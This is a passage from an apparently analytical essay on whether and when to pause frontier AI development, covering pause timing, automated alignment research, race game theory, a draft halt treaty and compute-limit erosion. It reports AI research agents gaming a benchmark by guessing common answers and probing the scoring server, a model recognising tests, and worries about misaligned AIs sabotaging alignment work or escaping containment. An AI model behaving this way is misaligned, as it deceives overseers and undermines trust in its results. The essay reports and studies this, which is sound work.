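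This answers the claim that a slowdown delays both sides equally. It gives less support to a complete stop today, because c would stay at its present level and researchers would gain only s(c) per year. If s is much higher for later models, researchers would gain more from a year's halt later.

The formula also assumes that researchers never run out of things to learn from a model. Suppose instead that there is a fixed amount to learn from each generation, that researchers learn half of what remains every six months, and that they stop learning from a model when the next one arrives. Suppose also that five generations remain before a dangerous one, and that society can add two and a half years in total to the timeline.

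| Use of the extra 2.5 years | Time with each generation | Stocks of lessons learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | Six months each | 2.5 |
| One halt at the first generation | Three years, then six months each | 3.0 |
| One halt at the last generation | Six months each, then three years | 3.0 |
| Spread evenly | One year each | 3.75 |

With these invented numbers, spreading the time out adds more than twice as much as one long halt. The pattern holds whenever researchers learn the easiest lessons first. A late halt beats an early one only if researchers can learn more about the dangerous model from later models than from earlier ones, which they probably can.

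Some proposals already look like this. A commenter under *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* thinks a slowdown can only work if development advances in steps, stopping after each one until people broadly agree that they understand the most powerful existing AIs. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause in which people solve alignment before the race resumes. He would keep restraints in force at every level, with standards that developers could realistically meet before moving to the next. The drawback is that somebody has to be able to stop development repeatedly, and current governments have not shown that they can stop it at all.

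### Pausing later, on a trigger

One participant in the 2023 debate favoured a conditional pause, which might be triggered by an agent's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. If an agent could do 80% of the subtasks this requires with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop until the developer could show that the danger would not arise.

The participant preferred this to an immediate pause mainly because researchers would have stronger models to study. It might also lead to a longer pause, since clearer evidence of danger should make people more willing to stop. It would also be easier to win support for, because almost everyone can agree not to build a very dangerous AI, and nobody has to give up anything they are already doing.

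Another researcher has roughly estimated the benefit of a late pause. They think the best time to pause is when AIs can first do all the work that safety research requires. Without a pause, that stage might last only a few months, with perhaps 7% of the effort going to safety. A two-year pause with 70% of the effort on safety would last about ten times as long and devote ten times the share of effort to safety, allowing about a hundred times as much safety work with AIs of that level. The researcher thinks this would cut the risk of an AI takeover, which they put at about 30%, by between a third and a half. That is a reduction of 10 to 15 percentage points in two years, well above the one point a year that Carlsmith estimates would make waiting worthwhile even for people who count only those now alive. The figures are guesses, but the pause would still be worthwhile by that standard unless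 the estimated reduction were several times too high.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has reasoned similarly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he did not join the 2023 call for a six-month pause because models at the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception. By September 2026 he thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His proposal includes checkpoints. For example, according to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, a model that can escape or bypass ordinary containment would have to pass certification before its developer took the next step. Amodei calls this pacing and rejects the word "halt", but it would work as a conditional pause for a model that could not pass.

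A trigger is useful only if people notice it in time. The researcher who favours the two-year pause thinks AI might go from matching human AI researchers to far surpassing them in under a year, possibly under four months. Governments could hardly begin negotiating in that time, so they would have to agree on the trigger, the tests and the response beforehand. The tests might also fail to set off the trigger, since Rodriguez notes that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

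Developers can also ignore the trigger. OpenAI did stop its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, which suggests that a worrying result can make a company act. But the outside testers then told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and by Rodriguez's account the company released it anyway. OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A conditional pause that depends on a company's own judgement is therefore less likely to hold when competition is strong.

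Waiting could also make a pause harder to achieve politically. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* raises the concern that economic incentives will matter more once AI can do most jobs, though it notes that unemployment might make people angry enough to demand a pause. It also notes that political support and the necessary rules take so long to develop that a campaign for an immediate pause may end up producing one at human level anyway. At least for campaigners, this makes pausing now and pausing later less distinct options than they sound.

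### A pause for security

One answer to Patel's question doesn't depend on alignment research. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published in November, Christiano argues that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself. He thinks there is a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If China could steal such a system halfway through an intelligence explosion, an American company that saw its models going wrong couldn't slow down without losing the race.

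Security work needs time and money but not better models, so the worry about losing touch with the frontier is not a reason against pausing for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as wanting the pause to last until both security and alignment are ready. But security work has a fairly clear endpoint, and nobody has described one for alignment.

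### When AIs do the alignment research

Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. If AIs could do most of the work, a pause of a year or two might produce as much research as people alone could in decades. Carlsmith considers this one of the main reasons to make automated alignment research safe. A good halt would therefore stop the training of more capable models but leave researchers access to existing ones, with enough compute to run a great many copies. It would also make companies less likely to put most of these AIs to work on capability research, which AIs that can do alignment research can usually do too.

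Anthropic tested the idea in 2026 on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. The usual score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

A score of 0 means the strong student did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means the bad labels did not hurt its performance. According to *Import AI 454*, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five days and 800 cumulative hours of research, while human researchers had reached 0.23.

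The success did not carry over well. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* reports that the best method scored 0.94 on new maths tasks but only 0.47 on code review, where good answers are harder to define. When Anthropic tried the method in training Claude Sonnet 4, a real product, the gain was half a point, which was not statistically significant. The agents had also cheated in several ways. One guessed the most common answers to the maths problems, and another probed the scoring server for the correct labels.

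AIs can already do alignment research quickly when their results can be scored numerically. There is no such score for the central problem, which is finding out whether a model that behaves well has good goals. Progress may also be uneven between fields. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, mentions that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If AIs are better at improving AI than at making it safe, automating research without halting AI development would make the race worse.

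Automation can save only so much time if people have to check work they don't trust AIs to do. If checking takes up 10% of a research project and only people can do it, AIs that do the other 90% a hundred times as fast would speed up the whole project about nine times. Even infinitely fast AIs would speed it up only ten times. If checking took up half of the project, the limit would be two times. To get decades of research out of a two-year pause, people would have to accept most of the results without checking them. That is reasonable only if the AIs are already honest and careful. A misaligned AI would have a motive and an opportunity to produce an alignment method that fails.

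Supporters of automation reply that the first automated researchers only need to be trustworthy enough to work under supervision on a limited problem, a much lower standard than being trustworthy enough to run the world. Carlsmith thinks it plausible enough that people can make such researchers safe and effective, and he would bet on them over the alternatives. Christiano is more doubtful. According to Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) speaks for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He does not think people are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI help, and says that making the risk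 very small would take many years of slowdown.

### Smarter humans instead

Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, and they want a halt long enough for the enhanced humans to solve alignment. They think the problem is too hard for even the smartest people today, and that people should not attempt it yet. This is the most complete answer to Patel's question from anyone who expects present methods to fail. It doesn't require stronger AI, or trusting an AI before anyone knows how to align one.

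Carlsmith's main reply is that using enhanced humans to do alignment research would probably take more than a decade. Scientists would first have to find an enhancement method that works, then create the enhanced people, who would still have to do the research. If the method involved changing embryos, those people would also have to grow up before they could start. AI could speed up the early biology, but the later work would depend on a small number of people thinking at the speed of biological brains.

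A twenty-year wait is defensible on the impersonal view, since at a background risk of 0.1% a year it adds about a 2% chance that something else destroys civilisation. It is much harder to justify on the person-affecting view, because more than a billion people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The larger difficulty is keeping a halt in force for that long while algorithms improve, and Carlsmith doubts that governments could. If the halt ends after five years, a plan that needs twenty may have produced no enhanced researchers, whereas five years of ordinary alignment research would still have produced some results.

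Enhanced humans might also be dangerous. Carlsmith notes that the usual reasons for expecting a powerful AI to seek more power also apply to people, and that enhanced humans' values would differ from other people's. This seems less worrying than the same problem with AI, because enhanced humans would start out with human feelings and there would be few of them, but enhancement still brings its own alignment problem.

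Whole brain emulation is a form of enhancement that could be much faster once it existed. It would copy the working structure of a person's brain into a computer precisely enough to keep that person's abilities and motives. Like AI researchers, these copies could run quickly and in large numbers, but people would have more reason to trust their minds. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still quite far away. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, so a huge increase in funding might speed it up substantially. AI could speed it up further, but the work would still depend on slow experiments with real brains, and he expects safe AI researchers to arrive sooner. Anyone pursuing emulation during a halt in AI development would also need the halt to allow large amounts of computing.

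### Now, later or not at all

The strongest reason to stop now is the belief that alignment research needs many more years, whoever does it. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible for this reason, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay, reached a similar view when models were far weaker. It argued that the world should ideally pause at once, because adequate protection needed scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule, and even decades might not be enough. People who trust only enhanced humans to do the research should also want to stop now, since they expect stronger AI to add danger and help very little.

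Stopping later makes sense to people who think that the most useful research needs models close to the dangerous ones, that AIs will soon be able to do much of that research, and that somebody will be able to stop in time. Patel's position depends on all three beliefs. The third looks the weakest after 2026, and it is the one that better science cannot fix. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards.

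How much later to pause depends on forecasts. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind says it is too early to pause, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wants AI companies to slow down substantially, though the two agreed on much more than Patel had expected. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Even a 20% chance is worrying for anyone who plans to pause late, because they would have to finish preparing by 2029.

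Someone who opposes stopping altogether on alignment grounds has to believe that research benefits from better models. They also have to believe either that researchers quickly learn what they can from each generation of models, so extra time adds little, or that the remaining risk is already small. The 2023 opponent held something like the second view, putting the risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%.

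## Could a halt be agreed and enforced, and for how long?

A halt gives researchers time only if rival developers stop as well, and many people doubt that any of them could risk it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts the reply of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. The think tank pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced plans for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Companies have the same worry about one another. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that AI leaders were coming to expect a slowdown, but that no single laboratory could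 risk slowing down alone.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who make this argument usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each will get a shorter sentence by informing on the other, no matter what the other does. Both therefore inform, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. If AI development works like this, each country will race no matter what its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Only something outside the game, such as a treaty with penalties, can then stop them.

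In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. Each does best by doing what the other does, so cooperation needs trust but not penalties. Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, because a country's own superintelligence could destroy it even if nobody else were racing.

He gives an example with two countries. If yours rushes and builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that you lead. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise your rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is 10%, and the world order is somewhere between one you lead and one your rival leads.

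If your rival is going to rush, you should rush too, since coming first means both a lower risk and a better world if all goes well. If your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and whether that is worth it depends on how bad a rival-led world would be. Let extinction be worth 0, a world you lead 1, and a world your rival leads v. Suppose also, going beyond Carlsmith's example, that the order after mutual restraint is worth exactly halfway between 1 and v, and that each country has an even chance of finishing first if both rush. Restraint is then stable when

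0.9 × (1 + v)/2 > 0.5

which is true for any v above about 0.11.

| Value of a rival-led world (v) | Neither rushes | Only you rush | Both rush | Only your rival rushes | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | No amount is enough |

The last column shows how confident you must be that your rival will hold back before you should hold back yourself. In the bottom row, where living under the rival is as bad as extinction, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the other rows it is a stag hunt, but a government that strongly dislikes its rival needs far more trust than one that could tolerate it. Inspections can supply some of that trust. They only have to raise each side's confidence above its threshold, not prove that the rival is complying.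 Loudly predicting that the other side will cheat lowers that confidence, and Carlsmith warns that such predictions can be self-fulfilling.

The incentives can also favor holding back more strongly than in a stag hunt. If a second racing country adds to the danger because each country might lose control of its own system, holding back may be the best choice even when the rival rushes. With v at 0.5, this is the case once the risk from a two-sided race exceeds about 73%.

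The incentives can be worse if one government thinks the danger is small. Suppose it believes rushing carries a 5% risk and restraint a 1% risk. With v at 0.5, it values rushing alone at 0.95 and mutual restraint at only 0.74, so it will race whatever anyone else does. It may not want an agreement that slows everybody down. Evidence about misalignment therefore matters for the politics as well as the science, because it can change what governments expect to gain from racing or restraint.

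### What would make a moratorium rational?

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a loss of control must be before two self-interested states would each choose a moratorium. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. In the model, one state is ahead of the other, and each chooses to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses moves more slowly but has no risk of losing control itself.

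A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C, and C is the key variable. There is also a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly guarantees victory, and so does the extra speed from racing. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × R − 1

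where R is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the rival races, pausing is still best when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × R − 1

which is a much higher bar. For evenly matched states, R is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pause even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
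| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt (Trust). Above the upper threshold, both states pause without needing any assurance (Safe Harmony). A fourth case, Subversion, occurs when one state is far ahead. The leader prefers to pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. With low uncertainty, a winner-takes-all prize and an 88% chance that the leader wins, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

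These thresholds are surprisingly low. A government that considered extinction ten times as bad as a safe victory is good would pause on its own in all three rows of the table. But the model's assumptions favor pausing. A state that pauses can still win the race, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. A mutual pause therefore always ends with alignment solved, which is what pessimists doubt. The model also has only two players and one decision, whereas real governments can change their minds after every election. According to the paper, adding more states would probably leave less room for a moratorium.

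In practice, a halt depends on how much harm leaders expect from AI. The paper argues that this expectation is rising, and cites open letters, polls and the national AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. These show more concern, but setting up an institute is a far smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a lead in AI. The paper concedes that the prospects for a moratorium look limited at present.

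### Technologies that people have held back

Societies have often held back valuable technologies, although some people doubt that any society can, whatever the game theory implies. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning, among others. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The genetic modification of people may be the best comparison with AI. It could make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, even without an explicit agreement not to. China imprisoned a man who had edited the genes of babies there.

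Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. Coordination also doesn't always need a treaty. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they can see it is a bad idea. If governments became convinced that superintelligence would kill whoever built it, they might need little more than that conviction to refrain from building it.

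These cases are weaker evidence about a race between great powers. Most were slowdowns rather than halts, and none of the civilian technologies promised lasting military supremacy. Weapons are a closer comparison, and efforts to limit them have had mixed results. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, but no agreement stopped the leading powers from building thousands. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

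Arms treaties have also tended not to last. The naval limits agreed in Washington in 1922 lapsed after 14 years, once Japan had withdrawn. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences after 30 years and the one banning intermediate-range missiles after 31. A halt of 14 to 31 years would still be much longer than most supporters of a pause ask for. Grace complains that people often treat a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

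### A draft treaty

Four researchers at MIRI drafted a full treaty for enforcing a halt, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but let other countries continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty is therefore meant to cover every country, with the United States and China in charge. Both would sit on an executive council that decides by consensus, and a technical body under the council would do the daily work.

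The draft's central limits are on training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over its code and data beforehand, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban is strict, since between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ further operations. The technical body could make exceptions, such as for safety tests or medical AI.

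To enforce this, inspectors have to know where the chips are. The draft gives countries 120 days to move every large group of AI chips to declared sites. A group is large if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so small hidden groups would be of little use for a banned run.

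New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. Existing chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

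Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared sites were doing. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so slower cables could let people use existing AI but not train more. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun a sample of the declared work. Chips that report reliably on their own use would make much of this unnecessary, but they would take another two to five years to develop, according to the draft's commentary.

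Much of this has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, and two resident government inspectors work at every American nuclear power station. The draft's rules for suspicious undeclared sites look weaker. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, but the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil. A veto would give the other side some reason for suspicion, but that side would then have to rely on its own satellites, spies and whistleblowers to keep watch, which the draft explicitly allows for.

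The treaty would also restrict research into better general training methods, ways of training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can do this research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

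That argument has weakened since it was published, because AI now does some of the research. The draft concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building better ones. It warns that a later agreement would also have to control what people use existing models for, which would be more invasive. In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wrote that AI's improvement of AI "is starting to happen across the industry" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Anyone enforcing a treaty signed now would have to distinguish a data centre where models answer customers' questions from one where they invent training methods, and the two may look much the same from outside.

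Inspectors cannot stop a country that breaks the rules openly, so the draft relies on diplomacy and sanctions, and finally on states disrupting the offending project themselves. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres in places that are vulnerable to attack, so that each side could respond if the other threw the inspectors out. He also discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors in which the fear of sabotage restrains rival projects. This would not require a treaty, but Carlsmith finds it dangerously unstable because a country that learned to protect its project would no longer have a reason to hold back.

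### Why compute limits wear out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A fixed limit therefore allows more capable AI every year, and a hidden project can catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a project with a fraction f of the leader's compute draws level after

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

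years. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the requirement halves about every eight months. A project with 10% of the leader's compute then needs 3.3 halvings, or about 2.2 years, and one with 1% needs 6.6 halvings, or about 4.4 years.

Most newer estimates show a faster fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, includes improvements made after the initial training, and estimates about 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It compares models that developers trained by the same recipe with different amounts of compute, to estimate how much capability compute alone adds, and credits the rest of the improvement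 to better methods. Its central estimate is a 6-fold fall each year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Project with 10% catches up in | Project with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
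| Ho and colleagues, top of their range | 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

The bottom of that range is no progress at all. Ho and colleagues could measure the effect of compute in only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, and these gave central estimates of 4-, 5- and 20-fold. The newer figure is a reason to plan for faster erosion, but it is not a precise replacement for the older one.

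These rates come from years when compute was growing quickly, and they might not continue under a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains depend on scale, because some important new methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. By its estimate, efficiency improved about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and scale-dependent changes account for 1,309-fold of that. The remaining gain is about 2.6-fold over roughly 11 years, or 9% a year. If only that part continued under a cap on compute, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would need more than 25 years to catch up. This is an optimistic extreme, because the paper studies only initial training, while much recent progress has come from later stages, and AI that does research could also speed up progress.

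The sizes of hidden projects matter as much as the rates. Suppose the leader was training on 100,000 chips when it stopped. Intelligence agencies would probably find a secret project with 10% of that, or 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues become unsure about detection at around 1%, or 1,000 chips. If limits on chips were the only restraint, a well-hidden project might therefore match the old frontier after roughly two and a half to four and a half years. It would still have to go further to reach superintelligence, since the leader presumably stopped before that point. A single discovery could shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

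Inspectors could respond by looking for ever smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that monitoring has to expand over time or start out very broad, and that the same hardware performance also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year. If the compute needed fell 3-fold each year, then after four years 16 of today's chips could do what takes nearly 1,300 now. Eventually inspectors would have to watch ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is their main reason for restricting research as well.

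How long a halt could last depends largely on whether those restrictions would work. Scher and colleagues designed theirs to hold for decades if necessary, but admit that the restrictions might fail. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could prevent catastrophic AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer, by controlling compute, but he thinks secret research might make a halt of several decades impossible. A government can plausibly stop research within its own borders, but it is much harder for the United States and China to be sure that neither has a secret programme, and the surveillance this would take is itself frightening.

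Carlsmith's estimate looks more realistic for an agreement between governments that distrust each other. A small team's research leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre, and the line between forbidden and permitted work would be hard to draw. Legal bans would still slow research, because most researchers want to publish, be paid and stay out of prison. Even restrictions that some researchers evade could therefore add years to the delay from chip controls alone.

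### Approving the next step

Most supporters of a halt want someone to be able to approve further development eventually. Within one country this is fairly simple. A company shows a regulator why its next model will be safe, and the regulator keeps the company's secrets from its competitors, much as aviation and drug regulators do, so the companies can remain rivals.

Between hostile countries, the same arrangement could leak the leading country's most valuable secrets. To judge whether an American project is safe, an international body would need to see how it works. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, or secretly working for China, the American government would assume that China would soon have the project's methods too. Any hidden project could then use them with whatever chips it had, which would shorten the rest of the halt. Carlsmith considers this a significant obstacle even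 for governments that sincerely want to cooperate.

The MIRI draft mostly avoids the problem by approving no new methods. Its inspectors see all the code for medium-sized training runs, and the technical body passes everything it learns to both Washington and Beijing, but developers may use only methods already on the approved list. The problem would return when the halt ended. If the same rules then applied to frontier models, each country would see the other's best work. The draft suggests that a single, globally monitored project might eventually take over, in which case there would be no competitors to keep secrets from.

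Countries could also share their methods from the start. The leading country would then lose its advantage in algorithms, and would be worse off if the agreement collapsed. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems might one day check a safety case without revealing its contents to people, or that governments might find evaluators neutral enough for both sides to trust, but neither option exists yet. A treaty that only stops development is therefore easier to design than one that also lets it resume, which makes a pause more likely to become a ban by default.

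### Who wants to stop, and who wants to slow down?

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement is the best-known call to stop. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and the AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories soon afterwards. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition is formally a pause, because it would end when those conditions were met. It also applies only to superintelligence, so a company could support it and keep training more capable models as long as everyone agreed that superintelligence was still some way off.

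Polls suggest that the American public is sympathetic to a halt. The institute's polling found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as confirmation, but the result they give is that 61% thought AI poses risks to humanity, which is a different question. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. These results show that a halt would not shock voters, but not that many people would choose a candidate because of it or accept higher costs to enforce it.

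In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the pause and ban Sanders had called for into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill has not become law. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That would leave most AI development legal but forbid the part that could most quickly outpace an international agreement.

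People inside the industry mostly ask for something weaker than a halt. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, because the world lacks them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise reads it as a request to prepare for coordination later, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatures therefore show support for developing these tools, but not necessarily for using them yet. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's wording careful and slightly vague.

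Amodei's September call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), went further, though he expected that progress would still seem fast. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards, and that democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where feasible. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that he acknowledged how hard it would be to verify compliance by authoritarian states. Global talks might also set a "speed limit" on how fast AI improves itself. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, but the rest of his plan depends on other companies and governments.

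In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei described a law that would let the government block risky training runs. The law might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

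The US government has shown that it can restrain its own companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings. These measures limited who could use finished models and did not stop anyone from training new ones, but they support Carlsmith's view that restraint is much easier within a country than between countries.

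Limiting the pace of AI research and banning superintelligence are different goals, but both require governments to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, because the political will for the whole agreement does not exist. People who want only a slowdown could support those early stages. The alliance would probably break up later, when they wanted to approve the next model and supporters of a ban did not.

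The United States and China may have taken a first step of this kind. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that after a summit in September 2026 the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Each government could accept that aim and still race if it believed its own developers would stay in control.

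## What does failed alignment work cost?

Whether a government expects its developers to stay in control of AI depends partly on what alignment research seems to have achieved. If that research fails, the money and careers that went into it are lost, but people who favour a halt worry more that failed research could leave the world worse off than no research at all. This could happen in several ways, and the evidence for them ranges from fairly good to almost none.

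### Does safety research speed up AI?

A model that does what people want is safer and easier to sell. The best-known technique for building such a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people will prefer. The developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI as a first step towards aligning stronger systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

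Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). One critic in the discussion thought ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on examples of good dialogue instead. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as counter-evidence, because Microsoft seemed to have built it without RLHF and it behaved too badly to be a viable product. This evidence was only suggestive, since an outsider had guessed how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

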